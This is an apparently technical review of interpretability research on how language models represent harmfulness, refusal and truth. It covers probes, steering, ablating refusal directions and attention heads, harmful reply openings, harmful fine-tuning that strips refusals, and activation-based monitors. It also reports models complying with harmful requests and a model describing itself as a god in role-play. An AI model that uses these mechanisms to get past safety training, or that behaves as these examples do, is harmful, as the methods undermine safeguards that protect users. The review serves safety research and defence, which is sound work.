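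The new probe kept working on general questions throughout two long conversations, but failed on questions about each conversation's topic. In one conversation, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end of each, the margins for questions on the topic had turned negative. This reversal appeared in nearly all layers where truth was readable at all. It was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and mostly absent in a 4-billion-parameter version.

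The model's answers changed as well:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | not reported |
| Chakras | 78% | not reported | 0% |

A check on general facts would have suggested that the probe was still working, when it was already wrong about the subject under discussion.

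The reversal could also happen quickly. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one arguing that it was conscious and the other that it wasn't, the margins swung back and forth as the speaker changed. In the chakra conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies undid much, but not all, of the change. Stories had far less effect, even a science-fiction story about a language model that becomes conscious. A replayed script that the model had not written worked about as well as a real exchange.

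Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is playing a role. The speed of the changes supports this interpretation, since it would be odd for the model to lose stored facts about chakras and largely recover them within one exchange. The opposite-day examples separate truth from only one kind of false answer, so the probe may again be detecting the answer that fits the role. Lampinen and colleagues don't report refitting a probe on the topic questions at the end of the conversation, which could show whether another direction still distinguished the true answers. The chakra results are easier to interpret than those on consciousness, where it is debatable which answers are true.

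### One truth direction or many?

The studies that disagree about whether a truth direction carries over from one task to another often measure different things. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a model's own answers were correct. The probes transferred between general-knowledge datasets but rarely to mathematics or biology, and training on six tasks did not produce a good probe for the seventh. Orgad and colleagues likewise found little transfer beyond similar tasks, after subtracting what the model's output scores already revealed. (They counted an AUROC of 0.2 as 0.8, so their results don't show whether a probe's predictions were reversed on a new task.) *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* mostly uses statements that are true or false in themselves, and finds good transfer between facts,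 definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. The same probes did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please the user, with AUROCs of about 0.55. But a probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them, and a joint probe in the study by Azizian and colleagues performed only slightly worse than the specialized ones. So some directions serve many tasks and others serve fewer, and a probe trained on one task often finds a mixture of the two. The angle between two probes is also a poor guide to how well they transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary explained 98%.

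## Where do harmfulness and refusal signals form before a reply begins?

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so ordinary prompts can't separate a signal of harm from a signal of refusal. Studies that try to separate the two focus on the last token of the instruction (position 12 in the Llama 3 example) and the post-instruction tokens (positions 13 to 17).

### A direction named after its effect

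The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024 is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. These labels describe the request, not whether the model refused it. The direction was named for its effect on refusal when the researchers intervened on it. They also filtered their test and validation sets, removing harmful instructions that the model seemed likely to accept and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This made the data cleaner but removed the cases that could have shown whether the direction represents harm or refusal.

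To choose among the candidate directions, Arditi and colleagues added up the probabilities of the few tokens with which a model usually opens a refusal, such as "I" for Llama 3 (as in "I cannot") or "I" and "As" for Qwen, and took the log-odds of the total. This let them compare directions without generating whole replies. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only make the model produce the word "I". The directions they selected came from between a quarter and just over three quarters of the way through the layers. For the final tests, they generated whole replies, searched them for stock refusal phrases and ran them through a separate safety classifier.

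### Requests that are harmful but accepted, or harmless but refused

Zhao and colleagues looked for the cases that Arditi's team had filtered out. They had noticed that chat models refuse harmful instructions much less often when the prompt lacks the post-instruction tokens. A model can draw on the whole request at both the last instruction token and the last post-instruction token, so they wanted to know what changes between the two.

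Their test uses four kinds of plainly worded instruction. Harmful instructions that the model refused form one cluster of activations, and harmless ones that it accepted form another. Zhao and colleagues then took the model's mistakes, harmful instructions that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused, and checked which cluster each was closer to. For an activation h, the score is

s = cos(h, refused harmful cluster) − cos(h, accepted harmless cluster)

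A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. The two hypotheses predict opposite signs:

| Instruction | Score if activations group by harm | Score if activations group by refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Positive | Negative |
| Harmless but refused | Negative | Positive |

As mentioned earlier, the mistakes grouped by harm at the last instruction token and by refusal at the last post-instruction token.

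Zhao and colleagues repeated the test at every post-instruction token and at the three tokens before them, averaging the score over the middle layers. Both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in every model only at the last instruction token. Other positions may still carry the signal in some models, because a position failed if either kind of mistake did not group by harm in even one model.

The test also measures only the dominant part of an activation. Suppose activations at position 17 have two parts, a refusal component of ±3 and a harm component of ±1. Refused harmful requests lie at (3, 1), accepted harmless ones at (−3, −1), and accepted harmful ones at (−3, 1). The accepted harmful requests have a cosine of 0.8 with the accepted harmless ones and −0.8 with the refused harmful ones, so their score is −1.6 and they appear to group by refusal. Yet the second component still separates harmful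 requests from harmless ones, and a probe trained on all four kinds of instruction would detect this difference. So harmfulness may well remain readable at position 17 after it no longer dominates the activation.

Zhao and colleagues themselves raise a different objection, which clustering can't rule out. Activations at the last post-instruction token may also group by harm, and the model may have wrongly accepted or refused these particular requests because it misjudged whether they were harmful.

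### The last instruction token changes from prompt to prompt

Post-instruction tokens are the same in every prompt, but the last instruction token may be a question mark, a full stop or an ordinary word. If the harmful instructions in a dataset tend to end in a word and the harmless ones in a full stop, the difference between their mean activations at that token will partly reflect punctuation.

The identity of the final token can confound readings along the harm direction, at least in some models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how much of the variation along that direction comes from the final token, and found that the token accounted for the readings in 71 of 75 training runs. Some signal remained among prompts with the same ending. For most training recipes, the same prompts scored high fairly consistently across models that shared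 a recipe (a corrected correlation of 0.74).

The same bias could produce the clustering result. If accepted harmful instructions come from the same collections as refused ones, they probably have similar endings, which would make them cluster at the last instruction token however the model interpreted their content. Matching the endings of harmful and harmless instructions would remove this bias. The results of a steering experiment by Zhao and colleagues are also hard to explain by punctuation.

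### A question that reverses the answer

In an ordinary chat, steering can't distinguish a harmfulness signal from a refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last post-instruction token, and adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. A model might refuse because it now represents the request as harmful, or because the added direction makes refusal words more likely.

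The reply inversion task pulls these explanations apart. It has four steps:

1. Turn the instruction into a statement about what the user wants, such as to make a cake.
2. Append the question "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'."
3. Record the answer without steering. It should be "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a harmful request.
4. Steer along one of the directions and see whether the answer changes.

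A harmful request now calls for a word of agreement, while a harmless one calls for a word that resembles a refusal. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models generally responded as follows:

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

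The harmfulness direction changes the answer as a change in perceived harm would. It produces "Certainly" here and refusals in ordinary chats, so it can't just be a push towards negative words or towards agreement. There is no obvious reason why a punctuation direction would have either effect.

The harmless row gives little information about the refusal direction, since the answer was already "No". In the harmful row, the answer would have stayed "Certainly" if the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful. Instead it became "No", which in this task means that the request is safe. The direction therefore seems to act on the choice of words, though it could also carry some information about harm that its stronger effect towards "No" masks.

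### Is "No" a refusal?

A reader who commented on the team's summary of the work pointed out that it uses "refusal rate" in two ways. In the ordinary steering experiment, the term means the share of replies that contain a stock refusal phrase, while in the inversion task it means the share of "No" answers. But a model that answers "No" has still answered the question. On this reading, the refusal direction did not produce a refusal in the inversion task, which counts against the claim that it controls refusal.

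The team confirmed that the figure was the rate of "No" answers. They said the direction is named for its effect, which is to lead the model to decline or to produce some other word with a refusing sense, depending on the context. They conceded that this may be shallower than true refusal, and they left open whether models have any general concept of declining to answer, rather than a habit of producing certain words. They expected that without the instruction to choose between two words, some replies would decline and others would amount to "No".

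The objection doesn't affect the main result, which depends only on the two directions having opposite effects. But it does weaken the case for calling one of them a "refusal" direction. The experiment allowed only two answers, neither of which was to decline, so it couldn't have shown that direction producing a real refusal.

### Two concepts, or one contrast read at two tokens?

The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds 0.16 in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. By themselves, such figures are weak evidence for two separate concepts, though people often cite them for that purpose. A signal can change direction when attention copies it from one token to another, as described in the account of stored results, so a single concept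 read at positions 12 and 17 could also give a low cosine.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes the harmfulness and refusal directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, so they differ only in the token at which the activations are read. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in the later layers, from about 20 to 28. A probe for harmful requests trained at token position 12 might therefore still work at position 17 in the middle layers but fail in the later ones. Nobody appears to have published that test, although it only requires comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one.

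Arditi and colleagues also selected their refusal direction, the best-known one, from layer 12 in Llama-3 8B, a close predecessor. If the two models are alike in this respect, that direction comes from a depth where harm and refusal are hardest to tell apart.

Chua and colleagues also have stronger evidence than a low cosine that harm and refusal are separate concepts. They computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of replies, using different contrasts. The harm direction came from comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, and the refusal direction from comparing refusals with harmful replies. At layer 27, the two harm directions were similar and so were the two refusal directions, while harm and refusal were close to perpendicular. A change in token position alone wouldn't produce that pairing. However, they chose layer 27 because the separation was clear there, and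 at layer 12 all four directions were close together.

### A detector that reads the request

If harmfulness dominates the activation at the last instruction token even when the model goes on to comply, that token is a natural place for a monitor. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, which classifies an instruction by the cluster that its activation resembles. They found that it performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B or better. Llama Guard is a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text.

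Latent Guard, reading Qwen2's activations, had its largest lead over Llama Guard on harmful requests that come with persuasive arguments, classifying 75% of them correctly compared with 17.8%. It also did well on harmless instructions that the model had wrongly refused, which matters because a detector that flags everything would score 100% on a set of only harmful requests. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal changed little, so this kind of detector may still work after a model stops refusing.

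For some reworded requests, Chua and colleagues found no harm signal at the last instruction token. The signal appeared only once the model was writing its reply, so a monitor at position 12 would miss those requests.

### Do the template tokens hold the decision?

Zhao's clustering locates a refusal signal at the end of the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the information in the template tokens. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested for this reliance in six chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one with the same number of tokens.

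The first test compared attention from the last token of harmful and harmless prompts. For every attention head, it added up the weight on the instruction and the weight on the template tokens that follow it. On harmful prompts, more heads shifted attention from the instruction to the template. One head in layer 17 of Llama-3-8B attended mainly to the word "tea" in a harmless request about types of green tea, but to the template's "assistant" token in a harmful request. This evidence is suggestive at most, because a head's weights add up to 1, so more weight on one region largely means less on the other, and a high weight doesn't prove that the information matters.

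The patching experiment gives stronger evidence. While the model processed a harmful prompt, Leong and colleagues replaced the values that attention retrieves with those from the matching harmless prompt, at either the instruction tokens or the template tokens but not both. They never patched the last token because they measured the effect there, by projecting its final activation onto the difference between the average harmless and harmful activations. They patched the most influential attention heads first, then added more.

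Patching a few heads at the template tokens moved the reading far towards the harmless side. Patching heads at the instruction tokens moved it much less, and in most models a wide gap remained no matter how many heads were patched. This looks like a stored result, in the sense used earlier, that the last token retrieves from the template tokens.

The instruction still matters, because whatever the template tokens store about harm must have come from it. The experiment shows only that the last token gets most of this information through the template tokens rather than directly from the instruction. Leong and colleagues also kept the patch in place while the models wrote full replies, and a separate classifier found that the models refused less often. This confirmation is useful because the projection in the first experiment measures how harmless the prompt looks, which is only indirect evidence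 of whether the model will comply.

They also tracked the signal through the layers of Llama-3-8B at each template token. When the model refused a disguised harmful request, the signal at the last few template tokens started low and climbed steeply in the middle layers to about the level of an undisguised request. When the model complied, the signal rose only a little. So in this model, evidence about the request seems to build up at the template tokens in the middle layers, and the reply seems to depend on how much builds up.

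Leong and colleagues call this signal harmfulness, while Zhao and colleagues call the signal they find at the last template token refusal. They disagree mostly about names. Both teams compare harmful with harmless prompts at template tokens, and Leong's comparison, like Arditi's, can't separate harmfulness from refusal. The inversion task supports the label "refusal" for the last token but doesn't establish what the earlier template tokens represent.

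### Declining for lack of knowledge

Models also decline some harmless questions because they don't know the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied this kind of refusal with 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, declined 147, and answered the other 402 incorrectly. Kazei calls the wrong answers confabulations because the model produces them fluently and with no sign of doubt.

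All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the training cutoff, and nearly all of those questions name a year. The model got two thirds of the obscure older questions wrong without declining any of them. It seems to decline because a question looks too recent rather than because it lacks the answer.

Kazei trained probes at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, to predict whether the model would decline or confabulate. In Qwen, performance rose through the layers to a peak AUROC of 0.944 in the deepest one. Because much of this can be predicted from the question's wording alone, the margin over text-only baselines is a better guide. That margin was 7.4 percentage points of accuracy in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, which is within the noise, although a refusal probe in that model gained 18 to 25 points on two other question sets. Probes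 trained to predict whether Qwen's answer would be correct did best in the middle layers and beat the text baselines by about 3 points at most.

In Kazei's steering experiments on Qwen, pushing on the late signal changed how replies opened but produced no more refusals than that opening did by itself. Kazei found three directions for refusal: one from the probe, one from a sparse autoencoder feature and one by direct optimization. They were 50° to 81° apart, yet steering along any of them turned most confabulations into replies that opened like refusals, usually with "As". Only about a third of these became real refusals, and the rest returned to answering the question. When Kazei made replies start with the same opening without changing the activations, about a third again became refusals.

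The opposite push turned most refusals into confabulations and left the correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the reply opens, not the knowledge behind it, which fits Zhao's description of the refusal direction as a push towards refusal words. The results for Gemma fit this account less well. Moderate pushes turned 30% to 40% of its refusal openings into real refusals, but a push longer than the activation itself turned 87% into real refusals.

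The two studies searched different layers, so their results don't establish that safety refusals form in the middle layers and refusals for lack of knowledge form at the end. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers to avoid directions that merely produce an opening word, but Kazei's signal peaks in those layers. Arditi's team also added their direction at every token, which may be why Gemma 7B's refusal to discuss yoga continued to the end of its reply, whereas Kazei intervened once, before the first word.

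*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate activation direction for each of 11 sets of refusals. The directions for safety and content policy resembled one another more than they resembled those for requests that were beyond the model's abilities or too vague to answer. Steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more of the harmful requests and refusing more of the harmless ones. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that the categories share a core of refusal features and that each has further features that shape the style of the refusal. The different reasons for refusing therefore seem to lead to a common mechanism for producing the refusal.

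## How far into a reply or a chain of reasoning does refusal last?

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues quote a refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat that is 325 tokens long. A refusal can continue that long without a lasting refusal signal. Once the model has written "I cannot fulfill your request", those words are part of its input at every later token, and the natural continuation is more refusal. This visible-text route, described earlier, makes it hard to tell how much of the refusal still comes from safety training.

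### Comparing a chat model with its base model

Qi and colleagues approached this by comparing chat models with their base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no safety training. At each token of a reply, they measured how much the two models' predictions differ:

D(k) = Σ p_chat(v) · ln( p_chat(v) / p_base(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities are for token k of the reply, given the request and the reply's first k − 1 tokens. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the models make identical predictions. Suppose the next token either starts a refusal or doesn't. If the base model gives refusal a probability of 10% and the chat model gives it 99%, the divergence is 2.22. If the probabilities are 60% and 70%, it is only 0.02.

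For the replies, Qi and colleagues used harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The divergence between the chat model and its base model was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, in both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that it fell from about 1.8 to 0.5 within 20 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. So safety training strongly affects how a reply begins, but if a harmful answer is already under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. A reply that starts by complying therefore tends to keep complying. Qi and colleagues call this effect shallow safety alignment.

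The divergence measures only how the models' predictions differ. A model's activations may still represent a request as harmful at token 50, where a probe could detect it, even if this no longer affects what the model writes. The divergence also doesn't show which model is safer. A high value late in a reply could mean that the chat model is safer than the base model there, that it is less safe, or just that its punctuation differs.

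Safety training adds little to a refusal after the opening words. Qi and colleagues gave base models the same 330 harmful requests and made their replies start with a few words of refusal. GPT-4 then judged whether the replies were harmful.

| Start of the reply | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
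| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting replies with two words of refusal removed about three quarters of the harmful replies in Llama and nine tenths in Gemma. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to start replies this way. In the chat versions, 96.1% of Llama's replies to these requests began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of Gemma's began with "I am unable".

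A refusal probe might therefore work at token 100 of a refusal even in a base model, because the text is plainly a refusal. The control with identical continuations, described earlier, would rule out this explanation.

### Why training mostly changes the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that training gives a model few chances to learn to refuse once it has started a harmful reply. People who write example replies don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

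Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns this into a mathematical argument. Let Harm(y) be a score from 0 to 1 for a complete reply y, and let h(t) be the expected harm given the first t tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might finish the reply. Training lowers the average harm, with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the base model. The gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to change the parameters, follows from a standard identity:

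∇E[Harm] = E[Harm(y) · ∇log P(y)] = Σ E[Harm(y) · s(t)]

The sum runs over the positions t because the log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The score function, s(t) = ∇log P(token t | earlier tokens), is the change in parameters that would make token t more likely.

Two steps simplify each term. First, s(t) depends only on the text up to token t, so averaging over the rest of the reply replaces Harm(y) with h(t). Second, for any given earlier text, s(t) averages to zero over the possible next tokens, because making one token more likely makes the others less likely. The average product of h(t) and a quantity with mean zero is their covariance, so

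gradient from position t = E[ Cov( h(t), s(t) | earlier tokens ) ]

A position contributes to training only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm. Suppose a model is equally likely to open with a refusal or with compliance, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of complying. If the expected harm is 0.05 after a refusal and 0.90 after compliance, the gradient of expected harm with respect to that parameter is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.85, or about 0.21. Twenty tokens into a compliant reply, the model might choose between two equally likely words that lead to expected harms of 0.90 and 0.88. The gradient is then 0.005, about 40 times smaller, and it would be zero if both words led to the same expected harm.

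Young defines the "harm horizon" as the point after which no token can change the harm. For replies without a sharp horizon, a position's "harm information" measures how much the expected harm varies with the choice of token there. The gradient at that position can grow no faster than the square root of its harm information. If each position had its own parameters, the divergence from the base model after training would shrink along with the harm information, which matches the measured curves.

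The derivation is sound, but the depth of refusal it predicts depends on how early the harm is settled. The base-model results suggest that two words don't settle it completely, since 16.4% of Llama's replies were still harmful after "I cannot", compared with 5.4% after "I cannot fulfill". The horizon also depends on the model, because h(t) averages over the model's own continuations. If a model sometimes stopped partway through a harmful reply, the harm would not be settled at that point, and training could reinforce stopping, which it can't do if the model never stops.

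Real models also share parameters across positions, so training on the opening changes later predictions too. Young argues that these side effects are unrelated to harm, and predicts that a chat model will differ from its base model late in a harmful reply without being more likely to break off and refuse. The 0.5 that remains in Llama-3.1-8B fits the first half of this prediction. However, the argument applies to replies that the model writes itself, so it doesn't establish how shared parameters affect behaviour after a harmful opening that the model would almost never produce on its own.

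Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a different explanation that also covers supervised training on written refusals. The training signal for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and they prove that the gradient vanishes as p approaches 1. A base model can already predict how a refusal will continue, so training on the later tokens changes it little. In their measurements on two Llama base models, p rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. They count values of around 0.5 as high, since a refusal can be worded in many ways. But at p = 0.5 the signal is still half its maximum, so this can explain why training on later tokens has less effect, but not why it would have none.

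Both explanations could be true, but they imply different results for words that are hard to predict and don't affect harm, such as the name of the helpline a refusal recommends. Supervised training would still change the model's predictions at such a word, while training on a harm score would not.

### Making refusal last longer

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples of refusals. Half the time the refusal came at the start of the reply, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 harmful tokens. They mixed in ordinary instructions with the model's original answers to preserve its other abilities. The training increased the model's divergence from the base model at later tokens and made it much more likely to recover from a harmful opening. Its scores on six general benchmarks changed little.

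Bach and colleagues instead looked for tokens that the base model favours more than the chat model does, and trained the chat model to give them lower scores in harmful contexts. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful ones. They had first applied a similar penalty during generation, without changing the model's parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that earlier penalty cut the rate of harmful replies after a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%. It acted only after the opening, so a model can still switch to a safe reply at later tokens if something pushes it away from the base model's predictions.

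| Training method | Model | Harmful replies after a harmful opening, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples (Qi and colleagues), 5-token opening | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Recovery examples, 40-token opening | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Penalty on base-favoured tokens (Bach and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Same penalty | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
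| Same penalty | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Same penalty | Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The two studies used different openings, so their figures for Llama-2 aren't comparable. The penalty is much less effective on Qwen-2.5 than on the other models.

Young derives a training objective that rewards the model for being ready to refuse at every position, including after harmful text. Beyond the harm horizon, the optimal solution adds a constant β to the log-odds of a refusal word. If the base model would break off 1% of the time, β = 3 raises this to 17%. The required β grows as the base model's chance of breaking off shrinks, so recovery deep inside a harmful reply may require a large β. This theoretical result suggests that recovery examples work because they create a training signal at positions that otherwise have none.

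Two other proposals move refusal away from the opening of a reply. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, add an explicit classification task, so that the model assesses the request and its own text so far whenever necessary during generation. This adds less than 20% to the computation. *Safety Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the position at which a model should refuse as a design choice and reports better safety scores in six models. It also finds that combining more models can make up for shallower refusals.

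A shallow refusal can also be protected without deepening it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can quickly remove a model's refusals, and Qi and colleagues found that it changes the predictions for the first few tokens most. So they tried a fine-tuning method that strongly limits changes at the first five tokens and only weakly limits later ones. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with this method, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model could still learn harmless tasks, though it did somewhat worse on mathematics, scoring 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

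### A drop at the end of the reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, and close it with a fixed marker before they reply. The model might therefore settle on refusing or complying at any point before the reply begins.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used a probe to track refusal through the reasoning. Their models included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-Qwen), which also appear in the studies below. DeepSeek trained both to imitate the reasoning of its much larger model R1. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the probe's refusal score rose gradually, levelled off at a high value and then dropped abruptly at the marker that closes the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff and conclude that the models recognise the harm and intend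 to refuse, but that something suppresses this intention at the last moment. Better-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

The probe was trained on last-layer activations at the final token of the closing marker, using harmful requests that the model refused as positive examples and harmless requests that it answered as negative ones. It was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. The frozen probe was then applied to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, with each text rescaled to a length of 100.

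A change of code is a poor explanation for the low refusal score at the closing marker, although a single row of the temporal generalization matrix cannot generally rule one out. The probe was trained at the end, so the low score is in the diagonal cell, where the probe is most reliable, and these models do often go on to comply. The high scores before it are in off-diagonal cells, so the plateau still needs checking.

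The training examples make the plateau harder to interpret. Every harmful request in them ended in a refusal and every harmless one in an answer, so the probe could have learned to detect harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. Suppose its score is the sum of a harm component and a refusal component. For a harmful request that the model will answer, the harm component might be +3 during the reasoning, while the text keeps discussing something dangerous, and +0.5 at the closing marker, with the refusal component at −1 throughout. The score would then fall from +2 to −0.5 only because the harm component fell. On this account, the plateau reflects the harmfulness of the request, not an upcoming refusal.

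Refitting the probe on activations from the plateau would help distinguish these explanations, but only if both the refused and the answered classes contained harmful requests. If the new probe could predict the outcome, the plateau activations would already contain information about whether the model will refuse. Applying that probe at the closing marker would then show whether the two positions encode this information in the same way.

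### What do the interventions add?

Yin and colleagues also traced the drop to particular attention heads. They ran the probe separately on the vector that each head adds to the residual stream at the closing marker. A few heads, mainly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score. When they set the output of the 3% of heads with the strongest effect to zero, the share of harmful replies fell below 10%. Without intervention, R1-Llama and R1-Qwen gave harmful replies to about 32% and 31% of the requests in JailbreakBench, one of the benchmarks.

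Ablating these heads also raised the probe's score, as expected, because the probe was used to select them. The increase in refusals is better evidence, and it suggests that the direction affects behaviour. If the refusal signal had merely moved to another direction at the closing marker, we would have little reason to expect more refusals from ablating heads that push against the old one.

But the ablation, according to Yin and colleagues' formula, scales a head's output at every token. It doesn't show that the heads act at the closing marker, since they may also have changed the reasoning before it. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that ablating many heads can also make the text incoherent, and a classifier that looks for harmful content may count an incoherent reply as safe. They also note that a head may serve other tasks and that the rest of the network can partly compensate for its loss.

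Yin and colleagues stopped the reasoning early, inserted the marker that ends it and had the model answer at once. The less reasoning they left, the less the probe's reading dropped and the more often the model refused. They took all these readings at the position where they trained the probe, so a change in how the model encodes refusal from one token to another can't explain the difference.

This result supports the idea that the model would have refused if it had answered earlier. But the refusal signal drops further after longer reasoning. If the signal stayed constant until the closing marker suppressed it, the drop should be about the same after short and long reasoning, so something must change during the reasoning that the probe can't detect until the closing marker. The plateau may look flat only because the probe comes from another position.

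The size of the drop can be used to select safety-training data, whatever causes it. From 40,000 safety-training examples, Yin and colleagues selected the 700 with the largest drop and trained R1-Llama and R1-Qwen on them. Harmful replies on JailbreakBench fell to 5.0% and 3.0%, nearly as low as after training on the full set (2.5% and 1.0%). The other selection methods they tried kept at least 5,600 examples, so it isn't clear how much the selection helped and how much any similarly small set would have achieved.

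### Finding the decision without a probe

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) located the decision whether to refuse by resampling the text, a method that doesn't depend on the model encoding refusal the same way throughout. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, four models wrote five chains of thought, and then five replies for each chain. A separate evaluator scored how fully each reply complied, from 0 to 1.

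In all four models, replies to the same prompt varied less when they followed the same chain of thought than when they followed different ones, so refusal was not fully determined before the reasoning began. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the standard deviation was only 0.003 once the chain was fixed. By the end of the reasoning, the text has almost completely determined whether this model will refuse.

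To find out when this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 prompts per model for which different chains led to opposite outcomes. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, had the model write ten new endings from each cut, and measured how much the outcomes varied. For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of endings that comply. It is 0.5 when the outcomes are evenly split, still 0.3 when they are split nine to one, and 0 when they all agree.

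The variation collapsed early in R1-Llama, often after the first sentence, but shrank gradually over the whole chain in GPT-OSS-20B. R1-Llama therefore has what this report calls an early commitment point on many of these prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B often has no single clear one. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the contrast can't be attributed to training alone.

Small differences in R1-Llama's first sentence could determine whether it refused or complied. For one request about identity theft, its compliance score averaged 0.00 over 15 continuations when it opened by noting that someone was asking it the question, but 0.98 when it opened by taking up the question as its own. Beginning in the first person was not enough to produce compliance, since a third opening that also did so scored only 0.18. The same sentences had similar effects in R1-Qwen, perhaps because both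 models learned from R1.

Yamaguchi and colleagues got these results on prompts they selected because the model sometimes refuses them and sometimes complies. On many other prompts, the model always refuses or always complies, so resampling can't show where the decision forms. It might form before the reasoning begins, or every chain might reach the same conclusion later.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed refusal directions by comparing prompts that a model consistently refused with ones it consistently answered. They took one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from all tokens of the reasoning. Ablating these directions made all four models comply more often, but it worked less reliably than in chat models that don't reason. It also typically reduced scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. A single direction therefore seems to account for less of the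 refusal in these models than in chat models.

### A drop at the first token of the reasoning

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, place the loss of refusal at the opposite end of the reasoning from the cliff. They compared R1-Llama, R1-Qwen and a larger R1-Qwen model with ordinary chat models from the same families. In each chat model, they identified attention heads that contribute to refusal, ablated them, and used the resulting change in activations to compute one refusal direction v(ℓ) per layer. They then followed the average projection through the text:

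S(t) = average over layers of h(ℓ, t) · v(ℓ)

While reading harmful prompts, the reasoning models had projections fairly similar to those of their chat relatives. At the first token of the reasoning, the reasoning models' projections dropped sharply, while those of the chat models stayed high. The gap between R1-Llama and its chat relative widened by 189% of the average size of the readings. The figure was 100% for the larger R1-Qwen and only 20% for the smaller one.

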